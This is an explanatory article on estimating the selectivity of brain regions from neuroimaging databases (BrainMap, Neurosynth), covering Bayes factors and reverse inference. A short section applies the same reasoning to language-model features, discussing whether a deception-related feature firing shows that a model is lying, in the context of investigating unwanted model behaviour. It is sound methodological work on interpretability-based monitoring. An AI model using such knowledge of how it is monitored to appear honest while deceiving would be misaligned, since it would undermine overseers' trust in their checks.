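# Estimating the selectivity of brain regions and language-model features from large databases

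## Inferring a mental process from an active brain region

Functional brain imaging measures which parts of the brain become more active while a person performs a task. Several databases pool the results of the thousands of such experiments published since the early 1990s. The three most relevant here are BrainMap, the oldest, whose contributors code each experiment by hand, and Neurosynth and NeuroQuery, which process the text of articles automatically. With such a database, a researcher can estimate how often a region activates across many different tasks, and so estimate its selectivity, meaning how much its activity reveals about the mental process behind it. Activity reveals little if the region activates in almost every experiment, but it would reveal a great deal if the region activated only when people read.

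Language-model researchers have built comparable records. They run a model over a large body of text and note which passages activate each internal component. They then use these records to infer what the model is doing from which components are active, much as neuroscientists use databases of experiments.

### What an fMRI study reports

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain fire more, the patch needs more oxygen, and local blood flow rises to supply it. Oxygenated and deoxygenated blood have different magnetic properties, so a scanner can detect the change, which researchers call the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal. The signal is slow, peaking about five to six seconds after the stimulus, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares,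 Magalhães et al., 2016).

*The coordinate-based meta-analysis of neuroimaging data* (Samartsidis, Montagna and colleagues, 2016) describes how brain scans usually become published results. The scanner takes a three-dimensional snapshot about every two seconds, typically for six to twelve minutes. Each snapshot divides the brain into 40,000 to more than 100,000 small volume elements, or voxels. Software then warps every participant's brain to fit a standard template, so that a given voxel is in roughly the same place in everyone. Nearly all authors use one of two templates, Talairach or MNI, which give each point x, y and z coordinates in millimeters.

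Analysts look for a contrast, meaning the difference in signal between two conditions. A researcher interested in reading might compare reading words with looking at meaningless symbols. At each voxel, the analysts estimate this difference for every participant, then combine the participants into a map of t statistics, which measure the evidence against there being no difference. They then apply a threshold, which has to be strict because with 100,000 voxels and the conventional 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 5,000 false positives. When an article reports an "activation", it means that a region passed the threshold in a particular contrast. A different control condition could change which regions pass. A region's absence from the results doesn't show that it was idle, because the test has only failed to reject "no difference" there. For this reason, Poldrack, Fletcher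 and colleagues (2008), in *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*, warn authors against implying that an activated region is the only one involved.

The voxels that survive the threshold usually form clusters. Authors could publish the whole map, but most print a table of peak coordinates, also called foci. A peak is the location of the largest t statistic in a cluster, though authors may report several peaks for a large cluster. In a sample of emotion data that Samartsidis and colleagues reproduce, one 1997 study with 11 participants has two peaks for happiness, at (−26, 28, 0) and (−34, 52, 8). The sample includes nothing else about where the study's happiness contrast produced activity. Researchers began reporting peaks when sharing large image files seemed impractical. Sharing them is now feasible, but many researchers still resist it. Coordinates in a standard space also let readers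 compare and combine results from different laboratories without access to anyone's images, as Laird, Eickhoff and colleagues (2011) explain in *The BrainMap strategy for standardization, sharing, and meta-analysis of neuroimaging data*. However, reporting only peaks discards much of the information in the image. Meudec, Dockès and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Peaks2Image* that most studies reduce an image of hundreds of thousands of voxels to fewer than 100 coordinates.

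### Forward and reverse inference

Forward inference runs from the mental process to the brain: given that a certain process is present, how probable is activity in a certain region? Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, give the example of mental imagery. If the vast majority of studies that provoke vivid imagery find activity in the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain, then it is reasonable to expect precuneus activity in the next imagery study. Reverse inference runs the other way. A researcher sees precuneus activity and asks how probable it is that the person was forming mental images. (The vocabulary is not quite uniform. Henson (2006) uses "forward inference" for something else, the use of qualitatively different patterns of activity to decide between competing theories of cognition.)

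Forward inference also has problems. A contrast isolates a mental process only if the experimenter can add that process to a task without changing the others. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, think this assumption is false in many cases and perhaps most. For example, asking people to press a button whenever a new picture appears adds a movement, but it almost certainly also changes how closely they attend to the pictures. Attributing the resulting activation to movement therefore depends on a theory about the task.

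Even if the theory is right, the inference can fail. Poldrack and Yarkoni imagine a perfectly pure test of working memory, the short-term holding of information in mind, that reliably activates the lateral prefrontal cortex. This would show that engaging working memory is sufficient to activate the region, but not that activity in the region requires working memory, since other processes might activate it too. Inferring that process P occurred because P activates region R and R is active is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The inference would be valid only if R were active when P occurred and at no other time.

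Even if a mental process activates a region most of the time, activity in that region may not be good evidence of the process. In a passage that Calzavarini and Cevolani quote, Yarkoni supposes that difficult working-memory tasks activate part of the prefrontal cortex 80% of the time. Activity there does not therefore imply an 80% chance of working memory. If pain, emotion recognition and recognition memory also activate it about 80% of the time, the forward inference is as good as before, but the activity gives no reason to favor working memory over any of the others.

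In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of this reasoning in the discussion sections of fMRI articles. Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* cites a study in which people could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic game. Punishment activated the dorsal striatum, which earlier work had linked to reward, so the investigators inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Claims made to the public went further. Slides from Poldrack's later lecture *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quote a report that pictures of the politician Fred Thompson increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". That region also contains Broca's area, which neuroscientists associate with language, so one could have inferred from the same activity that the viewers were using language.

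Reverse inference can still be useful. A doctor who diagnoses strep throat from a fever and white spots on the tonsils also reasons from effect to cause, and is often right. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish a weak use of reverse inference, which picks out hypotheses worth testing, from a strong use, which treats the conclusion as justified. An unexpected activation can prompt a good experiment even if it is weak evidence on its own. The strong use requires knowing how much the activation supports the conclusion, which depends on probabilities.

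### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects the two directions of inference:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

The vertical bar means "given". P(process) is the prior, the probability given to the process before anyone looks at the region. P(process | active) is the posterior, its probability afterward. P(active | process) is what forward inference estimates. P(active) is the base rate of activity in the region, whatever the person is doing, and it has two parts:

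P(active) = P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)

The last line shows how often the region is active when the process is absent. Yarkoni's example depends on this number, which a single experiment on working memory cannot provide.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. In this form:

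posterior odds = prior odds × [P(active | process) / P(active | no process)]

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In a simple case like this one, it equals the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged. In Yarkoni's example, the ratio is 1 if every other task also activates the region 80% of the time.

Poldrack illustrates the rule with the weather. Suppose rain falls on 20% of days, clouds appear on 30%, and it never rains without clouds. Given clouds, the probability of rain is 1.0 × 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. In odds form, the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4. Clouds appear on every rainy day and on one dry day in eight, so the likelihood ratio is 8 and the posterior odds are 2 to 1, which is the same probability. A third of cloudy days are therefore dry, even though every rainy day is cloudy.

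Selectivity, then, is how much more a region responds to one process than to the alternatives, and the likelihood ratio is one way to put a number on it. Any such number needs a stated comparison set. "Alternatives" might mean every other task in a database, or a handful of rival processes, or rest, and the answer can differ for each. (Neuroscientists have argued bitterly over which comparison earns a region the word "selective".)

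### Language and Broca's area

In a 2006 article, Poldrack used counts from BrainMap to apply the formula to the common inference that activity in Broca's area implies that the person is using language. BrainMap then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. Poldrack centered a cube 20 mm wide on a point in the left inferior frontal gyrus that an earlier study had found active in processing both the sound and the meaning of words, and counted the comparisons that reported activation inside the cube. Poldrack used BrainMap's own codes to identify which comparisons concerned language.

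| | Language | Not language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in the cube | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| No activation in the cube | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

Language comparisons activated the region in 166 cases out of 869, or 19.1%. The others did so in 199 out of 2,353, or 8.5%. Dividing one rate by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Poldrack set the prior at 0.5, so that language was as likely as not before the scan, and the posterior came out at 0.69. (Calzavarini and Cevolani give it as 0.65, but the counts yield 0.69.)

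The rise from 0.50 to 0.69 is weak evidence by a convention that Poldrack takes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. The Bayes factor is low because more than half of the comparisons that activated the cube, 199 of 365 in the table, had nothing to do with language. With 19.1% of language comparisons activating the region, the evidence would count as strong only if less than 2% of the other comparisons had activated it. A lack of activation was even less informative. Four-fifths of the language comparisons reported no activation there, and finding none multiplies the odds of language by only about 0.88.

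The prior of 0.5 was also generous. Researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task was not designed to engage the process in question, and Poldrack points out that the prior should be fairly low in those cases. With a prior of 0.1, the same Bayes factor gives a posterior of only 0.20. Taking the prior from the database, where 27% of comparisons concern language, gives a posterior of 166 out of 365, or 45%. But that 27% depends on what scientists chose to study and what BrainMap's contributors chose to enter, so it is hard to justify using it as the probability that a particular person doing a particular task is using language.

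Selectivity depended on the size of the region too. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of four widths around the same point:

| Width of cube | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 |

The Bayes factor for the smallest cube reaches the "moderate" band, though that estimate must be based on far fewer activations. Researchers who write "Broca's area" often mean a much larger region. In one standard atlas, the part of the gyrus usually called Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, and the Bayes factor for a cube of that size would presumably be between 1.7 and 2.3.

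Poldrack thought the most important limitation was that BrainMap's categories were too broad. "Language" covers reading, speech, grammar and meaning, and psychologists draw much finer distinctions in their theories than BrainMap's codes did. Even a large Bayes factor would have supported only the conclusion that some language process was occurring.

Critics have challenged the calculation on other grounds. Calzavarini and Cevolani describe a proposal by Edouard Machery to drop the prior and compare how well rival hypotheses predict the activity, so researchers need not defend a number like 0.5. Others, including Florian Hutzler, would compute every probability within the task at hand. Poldrack and Yarkoni allow that such narrower claims may be feasible, for instance that if a person is reading, a certain pattern of activity implies that they are decoding letters. This seems right, and it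 shows that the inference depends heavily on the comparison set. A region whose activity can't distinguish language from everything else people do in scanners might still distinguish two processes that both occur in reading. Testing this would require enough experiments on reading, rather than BrainMap's wide sample.

Experimenters can also raise the prior probability of the mental process, either by choosing a task likely to engage it or by finding behavioral evidence for it. Poldrack's example is a study of moral dilemmas by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred emotional engagement from brain activity and also timed the answers. People took longer to call an action appropriate than inappropriate when the dilemma was personal, and the pattern reversed when it was impersonal. If slow answers are a sign of emotional conflict, these response times make emotional engagement more probable,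 and the inference depends less on the brain activity.

### From brain regions to language-model features

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, it computes long lists of numbers for each token. A neuron is a single unit in this computation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the hidden units of the model's MLP layers, which transform each token's numbers separately. A neuron "fires" on a token when its value there is well away from zero. Many neurons fire on inputs with no evident connection, which makes them less suitable to catalog. In the best-known case, recalled in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, one neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

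Many researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, a weighted mixture of many neurons' values that the researcher treats as one unit. Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to represent the model's activity as a few active features out of many thousands. They now disagree about whether moving away from neurons was necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress a difficulty with sparse autoencoders themselves, which is that the features they produce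 are not the only way to divide up the same activity.

Poldrack's criticism of inferring a mental process from an active brain region also applies to language-model features. If a feature fires on passages about lying and then fires while the model is answering a customer, it doesn't follow that the model is lying. The feature may fire just as readily on crime fiction, advice about honesty, or a customer's complaint of having been deceived. As with activity in Broca's area, how much its firing should raise suspicion depends on a likelihood ratio and a prior. This matters to developers because, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Content can also be present in a model's activity without the model using it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which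 models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, so a feature could be an excellent sign that a text concerns deception without affecting what the model does next.

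## BrainMap: experiments coded by hand

Poldrack could count language comparisons in 2006 only because people had already read 749 papers and recorded in the BrainMap database what each comparison was about. Peter Fox conceived the database in 1987, and a group at the University of Texas Health Science Center in San Antonio built it with money from private foundations, the Office of Naval Research and later the National Institutes of Health, as *ALE meta-analysis workflows via the BrainMap database* (2009) recounts.

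### From an article to a record

Suppose an article reports on the n-back task, in which volunteers follow a series of letters and press a button whenever the current letter matches the one n steps earlier. They do the task with printed letters, then with spoken letters, and also do an easy control task. BrainMap records the article as one "paper". Under it, a coder enters the participant groups and the conditions, and describes each condition by its stimuli, instructions and required response.

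The next step is to code the experiments. BrainMap calls each contrast an experiment, so the article might contain two, one comparing printed letters with the control task and one comparing printed letters with spoken ones. Each experiment has its own list of peak coordinates.

The coder also gives each experiment three kinds of code, defined in *Scribe Version 3.6*, the guide to BrainMap's data-entry program. Context is the purpose of the experiment, such as "normal mapping" (comparing conditions in healthy people) or finding the effects of a disease. Paradigm class is the task, here n-back. Behavioral domain is the mental operations that the contrast is likely to isolate. The two n-back experiments differ in behavioral domain. Comparing printed letters with the control task isolates working memory, but comparing printed with spoken letters mostly isolates seeing and hearing, so the coder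 should add perceptual domains there. An experiment can have several codes of each kind.

In 2012 the vocabulary had 83 paradigm classes and five behavioral domains: action, cognition, emotion, perception and interoception (sensing the body's internal state). *Automated regional behavioral analysis for human brain images* (Lancaster, Laird and colleagues, 2012) lists 51 sub-domains within these five, such as working memory and thirst.

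Staff and students in San Antonio code papers every day. Outside researchers also contribute entries, usually because they are planning a meta-analysis and want its studies in the database, but they rarely code their own articles. BrainMap's staff and faculty check every entry before adding it. For the first 300 papers, the team took ten highly cited articles from each of 30 prolific laboratories. After that, it chose papers for its own meta-analyses on topics such as pain, language and working memory, so how common a label is in BrainMap depends partly on which meta-analyses researchers wanted to do.

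Having to read each paper limits how much of the literature BrainMap can cover. It keeps one collection of functional studies and another of structural studies. The structural studies use voxel-based morphometry, which compares the amount of gray matter at each voxel between groups, typically patients and healthy people. Laird and colleagues counted both collections in 2011 and estimated how much of the literature each contained. BrainMap's website also has an undated count for an unnamed collection, which must be the structural one because the functional collection was already larger than that in 2011.

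| | Functional, 2011 | Structural, 2011 | Structural, website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 2,114 | 729 | 1,857 |
| Experiments | 9,994 | 2,231 | 6,404 |
| Coordinates | 79,577 | 15,206 | 38,984 |
| Share of eligible literature | about 20% | about 78% | not given |

*Finding specificity in structural brain alterations through Bayesian reverse inference* (Cauda, Nani and colleagues, 2020) reports that in April 2018 the two collections together held over 19,000 experiments from more than 4,000 publications.

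### Decoding a region

Researchers call it decoding when they use a database to find which labels go with a region. NBCLab's *Appendix I*, by the group behind the NiMARE meta-analysis software, sets out BrainMap's method:

1. Select every experiment with at least one peak in the region.
2. For each label, count the experiments that have it, the selected experiments that have it, and the foci that all experiments with the label report anywhere in the brain.
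3. Compute the base rate: P(selected) = selected experiments / all foci in the database.
4. Compute the rate for the label: P(selected | label) = selected experiments with the label / foci from experiments with the label.
5. Divide the second rate by the first. The result is the forward likelihood, which is above 1 if the label goes with more activity in the region than usual.
6. Compute P(label) = experiments with the label / all uses of any label, and apply Bayes' rule: P(label | selected) = P(selected | label) × P(label) / P(selected).

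The method then runs two significance tests. A binomial test, which treats each focus as one trial, checks whether experiments with the label activate the region more often than expected from the base rate. A chi-square test checks whether having the label and being selected are independent. If fewer than five selected experiments have a label, the method sets both p-values to 1, which in effect ignores the label.

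Dividing the number of experiments by the number of foci (reported peaks) gives roughly the chance that any one peak lands in the region. An experiment that reports 24 peaks has three times as many chances to have one in the region as an experiment that reports eight, whatever the task. If pain studies tend to report many peaks, then without this division pain would seem to activate nearly every region.

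A hypothetical database of 1,000 experiments and 8,000 foci illustrates the effect. Each experiment has two labels, so there are 2,000 label uses. A hundred experiments have a peak in the region, so P(selected) is 100 / 8,000, or 0.0125.

| | Speech | Pain | Thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with the label | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Selected experiments with the label | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Foci from experiments with the label | 800 | 2,400 | 80 |
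| P(selected given label) | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| Forward likelihood | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| P(label given selected) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Speech and pain each account for 30 of the 100 selected experiments. But pain experiments report three times as many foci as speech experiments, and after adjusting for that, the pain experiments activate the region at exactly the average rate across labels. At the base rate, the 800 speech foci would give 10 selected experiments, and the probability of getting 30 by chance is less than one in a million. Thirst has the highest forward likelihood, but only four experiments have that label, so the method excludes it.

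The chi-square test wouldn't reveal the problem with pain, because it counts experiments rather than foci. Speech and pain have the same experiment counts, so both would look highly significant. A user who reads only the "reverse inference" p-value could therefore conclude that the region is selective for pain, even though the forward likelihood for pain is 1.

The forward likelihood also differs from the likelihood ratio used for Broca's area, because its denominator covers the whole database, including experiments that have the label. Comparing speech experiments only with those that lack the label gives 0.0375 / 0.0097, or about 3.9 instead of 3.0.

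Dividing by the number of foci makes sense only if each experiment was selected because of a single peak. Some researchers instead group experiments by the similarity of their whole activation maps and then decode each group. NBCLab advises against weighting by foci in that case, because experiments aren't assigned to groups on the basis of individual peaks.

P(label | selected) is also easy to misread. In the example, 30% of the selected experiments concern speech, but the posterior is only 0.15 because each experiment has two labels and the method divides the probability between them. With thousands of labels, the posteriors become tiny. NBCLab's *Meta-Analytic Functional Decoding* applies the method to studies with peaks in the amygdala, using Neurosynth's labels, which are words from abstracts. The word "amygdala" appears at 6.4 times its base rate, but its posterior is about 1%, slightly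 below that of "magnetic", a common word with no significant link to the region. Neurosynth's own formula, with a prior of 0.5, gives "amygdala" a posterior of 95%. Most of the difference comes from the prior, which is less than 0.2% in BrainMap's method. Neither figure is the probability that a person is in some mental state, a reading that NBCLab calls "a very poor interpretation".

BrainMap's users also have a simpler tool, a plug-in that Lancaster and colleagues wrote for an image viewer. It compares the share of a sub-domain's foci that fall in the region with the region's share of the brain's volume. If the region fills 1% of the brain and contains 4% of the foci for speech, that counts as evidence for speech. Because the plug-in compares the foci with an even scatter over the brain, not with other mental processes, a region where foci of every kind are common can pass the test for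 many sub-domains. For example, a sphere 12 mm in radius in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, was significant for seven sub-domains.

### BACON: comparing two maps with a Bayes factor

A group in Turin developed another way to use BrainMap, first for brain disorders. In 2020 Cauda and colleagues replaced "process" with "disorder" and "activity" with "alteration", and asked how probable a disorder is, given altered gray matter at a voxel. Forward inference helps little here because most disorders alter the same places. In the group's earlier work, more than 90% of the disorders had at least one reported alteration in regions such as the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.

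The method starts with two maps, one from experiments on the disorder of interest and one from experiments on all the others. Each map comes from activation likelihood estimation (ALE), the standard way to pool peaks. ALE replaces every peak with a three-dimensional bell curve, since the true location is uncertain, and makes the curve narrower for studies with more participants. If L₁ to Lₙ are the resulting values for n studies at one voxel, the voxel's score is

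ALE = 1 − (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × … × (1 − Lₙ)

A Bayes factor then compares the two maps at each voxel. Cauda and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal priors, so the posterior is BF / (1 + BF). Costa, Manuello and colleagues (2021) released the method as a tool for structural and functional data in *BACON* ("Bayes fACtor mOdeliNg").

The results of its largest recent use depended heavily on the comparison set. In *Identification of a diagnosis-selective neurobiological substrate for bipolar disorder, major depressive disorder*, Liloia, Rocca and colleagues (2026) looked for places where gray matter loss indicates bipolar disorder, major depression or schizophrenia. They required a posterior of at least 0.95, which with equal priors means a Bayes factor of at least 19. With a prior of 0.1, the same Bayes factor would give a posterior of only 0.68. When they compared each disorder with other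 psychiatric disorders, a cluster in the right middle temporal gyrus was selective for bipolar disorder and one in the posterior dorsal anterior cingulate was selective for schizophrenia. Both remained when they added random simulated experiments, up to 30% of the total, to stand in for unpublished results. Two other clusters for bipolar disorder disappeared at 6%, a published estimate of the share of experiments missing from BrainMap. Major depression had no robust cluster.

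Then they added 65 neurological diseases to the comparison set, and no selective cluster remained for any of the three disorders. A doctor who already knows that a patient has a psychiatric disorder might learn something from the cingulate cluster, but one who hasn't ruled out neurological disease would learn much less. The size of the new comparison set may explain part of the change. For schizophrenia, the set grew from 330 experiments to 898, and by the formula above an ALE score can only rise as experiments are added. Unless the software corrects for this, a larger comparison set will lower the Bayes factor even if the new diseases affect the region only as often as the old ones did.

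Researchers have also applied BACON to mental processes. *Selectivity of timing* compares experiments on the perception of time with all other experiments and outlines the areas with a posterior of 0.4 or more. With BACON's equal priors, a posterior of 0.4 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 0.67, so an area could qualify even if its activity was slight evidence against timing.

### What coders add, and what they miss

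The best argument for hand coding is that one article can contain contrasts about quite different things. A program that labels whole articles would attach "working memory" to every peak in the n-back article, including those that reflect only the difference between seeing and hearing. BrainMap's coders can label each contrast separately. They also describe the conditions, which lets researchers group experiments by details such as the stimulus. The 2009 article on ALE workflows pooled 197 experiments on word generation, in which people produce words in response to a cue, and then split them by stimulus. Experiments with spoken cues converged on the left auditory cortex and Wernicke's area, and those with visual cues on the visual cortex. Without the split, a reader might have taken all these regions for parts of a word-generation network.

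BrainMap has a separate record for each contrast, but contrasts from the same article usually share participants and often share a condition. In *A bias-accounting meta-analytic approach refines and expands the cerebellar behavioral topography*, Magielse, Manoli and colleagues (2025) found 2,322 BrainMap experiments with peaks in or near the cerebellum. These came from only 1,109 studies, so they merged the experiments within each study. BrainMap's decoding method doesn't do this, so an article with five similar contrasts can count five times, which makes the p-values too small.

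The controlled vocabulary spares users from guessing whether two authors mean the same thing by different words, but it also limits what they can ask. Poldrack complained that "language" was too broad a category, and by 2012 coders could choose among spelling, sound, meaning, syntax and speech. The coding of emotion was less specific. By Lancaster and colleagues' counts, about 70% of the foci under emotion belong to the sub-domain "Other", so decoding reveals little about which emotion a region is associated with. Paradigm classes can hide differences between tasks. *The cognitive paradigm ontology* (2012) points out that tasks that share a name can differ greatly in their stimuli, instructions and responses.

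The coders revise the vocabulary as similar studies accumulate. They filed the first study to use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a changing rule for sorting cards, under "Deductive Reasoning". Once the database holds four papers of the same kind, the coders usually create a new class, search for every matching entry and recode it by hand. A new psychological concept therefore gets its own category only after enough papers use it and somebody has time to go back through the old ones.

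Magielse and colleagues chose BrainMap for their main analysis because they trusted its labels more than Neurosynth's. They couldn't tell how many of the studies that Neurosynth filed under "action" involved any action rather than just using the word. They also repeated the analysis in Neurosynth, which had substantially more experiments.

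## Neurosynth: words in articles used as labels

Neurosynth covers more experiments than BrainMap because software, rather than people, collects the peak coordinates from each article and labels the article by the words in it. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced the system with 100,953 peaks from 3,489 articles in 17 journals. BrainMap's functional collection held fewer peaks that year, after more than two decades of work.

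### Collecting the peaks

A program called a parser collects the peaks from the web version of an article. It searches every table for rows that look like coordinates, guesses which columns hold x, y and z, and discards any coordinate with a value beyond 100 mm in either direction. It skips coordinates in the running text and in supplementary files. Yarkoni and colleagues checked the parser against 3,501 peaks that people had copied by hand from two years of the journal *Cerebral Cortex*. It found 2,929 of them (84%), and faulty HTML explained most of the misses. Of the 3,334 peaks the parser collected, 106 (3%) were false and 299 were genuine peaks that the human coders had left out.

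A bigger limitation is that the parser pools all the tables in an article, mixing peaks from different contrasts, and can't tell a decrease in activity from an increase. If an article lists regions that were less active during a memory task than at rest, Neurosynth records them as activations. Yarkoni and colleagues found few decreases when they coded studies of pain and touch by hand. Increases made up 94% of 1,863 peaks from comparisons of pain with rest, and 83% of 548 peaks from comparisons of strong with weak pain. The researchers warned that the balance might differ in other areas of psychology.

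The software also infers from an article's vocabulary whether its coordinates are in MNI or Talairach space. "MNI", or the name of an analysis package that uses MNI by default, is evidence for MNI, and the names of two other packages are evidence for Talairach. If an article contains both kinds of word, the software does not convert its coordinates. In a sample that the team checked by hand, the software correctly identified 58 of 66 MNI studies but only 15 of 31 Talairach studies. Neurosynth's main results of 2011 did not correct for the difference between the spaces. The website now converts the studies it identifies as Talairach, and Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a success rate of about 80%. That fits the sample if unlabeled studies count as MNI, which is in effect how the software treats them. It then handled 79 of the 97 studies correctly, whereas assuming MNI for all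 of them would have been right for 66. The developers advise against drawing strong conclusions about fine-grained location from anything on the site.

They are also frank about the quality of the individual records, writing that "the results only look sensible because of the sheer volume of data". The 2011 paper argues that the totals can be trusted because the parser's errors don't depend on the words in the article. Such errors blur every term's map but don't favor one term over another. This argument is convincing for missed and misread coordinates, but less so for decreases in activity, which could be more common in studies of some topics than of others.

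### Labeling by words

Neurosynth has used two rules for attaching terms to studies. In 2011, Yarkoni and colleagues searched the full text and gave a study a term if the term made up at least one in every 1,000 words. The current website uses abstracts. Neurosynth's *Term-based meta-analyses* defines the set for each term as the studies whose abstracts include it at least once, and NiMARE's *Neurosynth and NeuroQuery*, a guide to downloading the data, recommends the labels derived from abstracts. (The FAQ page still describes the full-text method in its outline of the pipeline, but refers to abstracts when it explains the maps.)

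The accuracy figures in the 2011 paper therefore come from a different labeling rule than the one behind the maps people download today. The change probably did little harm, because when Yarkoni and colleagues searched only titles, they kept just 10% to 20% of the studies for most terms and still got maps that looked very similar, though somewhat less sensitive.

To choose the terms, the developers list every word or phrase that is frequent in at least 20 studies. They then sort through several thousand candidates by hand and keep those they judge to have psychological or anatomical content, such as "emotion" but not "necessary". They admit that they are "not very principled about this" and have probably missed some terms that others would include. Neurosynth's *Meta-analyses* now lists 1,334 terms, including "action observation" and "working memory".

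Using these terms as labels assumes that a study that uses a word is about the process the word names. The developers call this the lexical assumption, and it is often false. "Pain" may refer to a burn or to a social rejection. Thomas Nichols, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, points out in a talk on it that researchers can use many terms that have little to do with their experiment. Turner, Appaji and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* that a search for "schizophrenia" even finds papers about people "without schizophrenia".

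The hand check of pain and touch shows roughly how often the assumption fails. Yarkoni and colleagues examined 265 studies that often used words such as "painful", "noxious" or "tactile". Only 163 (62%) included a contrast that directly tested pain or touch. Most of the others were on related subjects, such as empathy for pain or the effects of acupuncture. Of the 8,246 peaks the parser had collected from all 265 studies, 3,944 (48%) passed the check. So more than half of the peaks that Neurosynth would have filed under these words did not come from a suitable contrast, although most of the coordinates themselves were correct.

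Words also don't correspond neatly to concepts. Neurosynth treats "pain", "nociception" and "noxious" as three unrelated labels, and it can't easily separate disgust from negative emotion in general, because both appear in the same articles. One remedy is a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Neurosynth offers sets of 50 to 200 topics. One set, *v5-topics-100*, has 100 topics drawn from the abstracts of all 14,371 articles in the database as of July 2018. Topics reduce the problem of synonyms, but they still describe whole articles rather than contrasts.

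### The uniformity test and the association test

Neurosynth reduces each study to a set of yes-or-no answers. A voxel counts as active in a study if it lies within 10 mm of any peak in the article. With voxels 2 mm wide, one peak makes about 500 of them active, and further peaks in the same place change nothing. The study also either has a given term or lacks it. For one voxel and one term, every study therefore belongs in one of four cells. Here is a hypothetical database of 10,000 studies:

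| | Voxel active | Voxel not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study has the term | 70 | 280 | 350 |
| Study lacks the term | 965 | 8,685 | 9,650 |
| Total | 1,035 | 8,965 | 10,000 |

The voxel is active in 20% of the studies that have the term and 10% of those that lack it.

Neurosynth counts each article once, so it avoids BrainMap's problem with several similar contrasts from the same article. But NBCLab's *Neurosynth Discrete Decoding* notes that Neurosynth's method, unlike BrainMap's, does not adjust for the number of peaks. A term whose studies report many peaks could therefore appear to be associated with many regions.

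The uniformity test uses only the top row of the table. It asks whether studies with the term activate the voxel more often than they would if their activations were spread evenly over the brain's gray matter. Suppose that each of the 350 studies activates 6% of the gray matter on average. An even spread would then make the voxel active in 21 of them. The actual number is 70, and a chi-square test converts the difference into a z-score of about 11. (A z-score measures how far a result is from what chance would produce, and values beyond about 2 are conventionally significant.)

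Passing this test is weak evidence of selectivity. If another term, also used by 350 studies, had nothing to do with the voxel, those studies would still activate it at about the same rate as the rest of the database, roughly 10%, or 35 studies. That is well above the 21 expected from an even spread, and the z-score would be about 3. BrainMap's image-viewer plug-in has the same weakness because it also compares activations with an even spread.

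The association test compares the two rows. If the term made no difference, about 36 of the 350 studies would report activation at the voxel. The observed count of 70 gives a z-score of about 6.0, whereas the z-score for the unrelated term would be about zero. The z-score would be negative if studies with the term reported activation there less often than other studies.

In 2011, Yarkoni and colleagues got quite different results depending on which test they used. Studies of working memory consistently reported activation in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior insula. But when they compared these studies with others, the most selective areas were the anterior prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex. For emotion, the areas that stood out in this comparison were the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Studies of emotion also consistently reported activation in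 some frontal regions, but activation there was evidence against emotion because other studies reported it even more often.

Neurosynth's tutorial *MKDA Chi-Squared and large-scale association tests* explains that a high z-score in the association test is evidence only of a difference greater than zero. A region with a high z-score therefore isn't necessarily selective. In the example, a z-score of 6.0 would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tries, but the likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 10%, or 2, which is weak evidence on the scale that Poldrack used for Broca's area. With ten times as many studies in the same proportions, the z-score would rise to about 19 and the likelihood ratio would still be 2.

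### The posterior and its fixed prior

Neurosynth also calculates the probability that a study has the term, given that the voxel is active. This needs a prior, and Neurosynth always sets it at 0.5. With even odds, Bayes' rule reduces to

P(term | active) = P(active | term) / [P(active | term) + P(active | no term)]

In the example this is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10), or 67%. But only 70 of the 1,035 studies that report activation at the voxel (6.8%) use the term. The two figures differ only in the prior probability that a study uses the term, which is 50% for the first and the actual share, 3.5%, for the second. In both cases the activation doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1 with the first prior and from about 1:28 to about 1:14 with the second.

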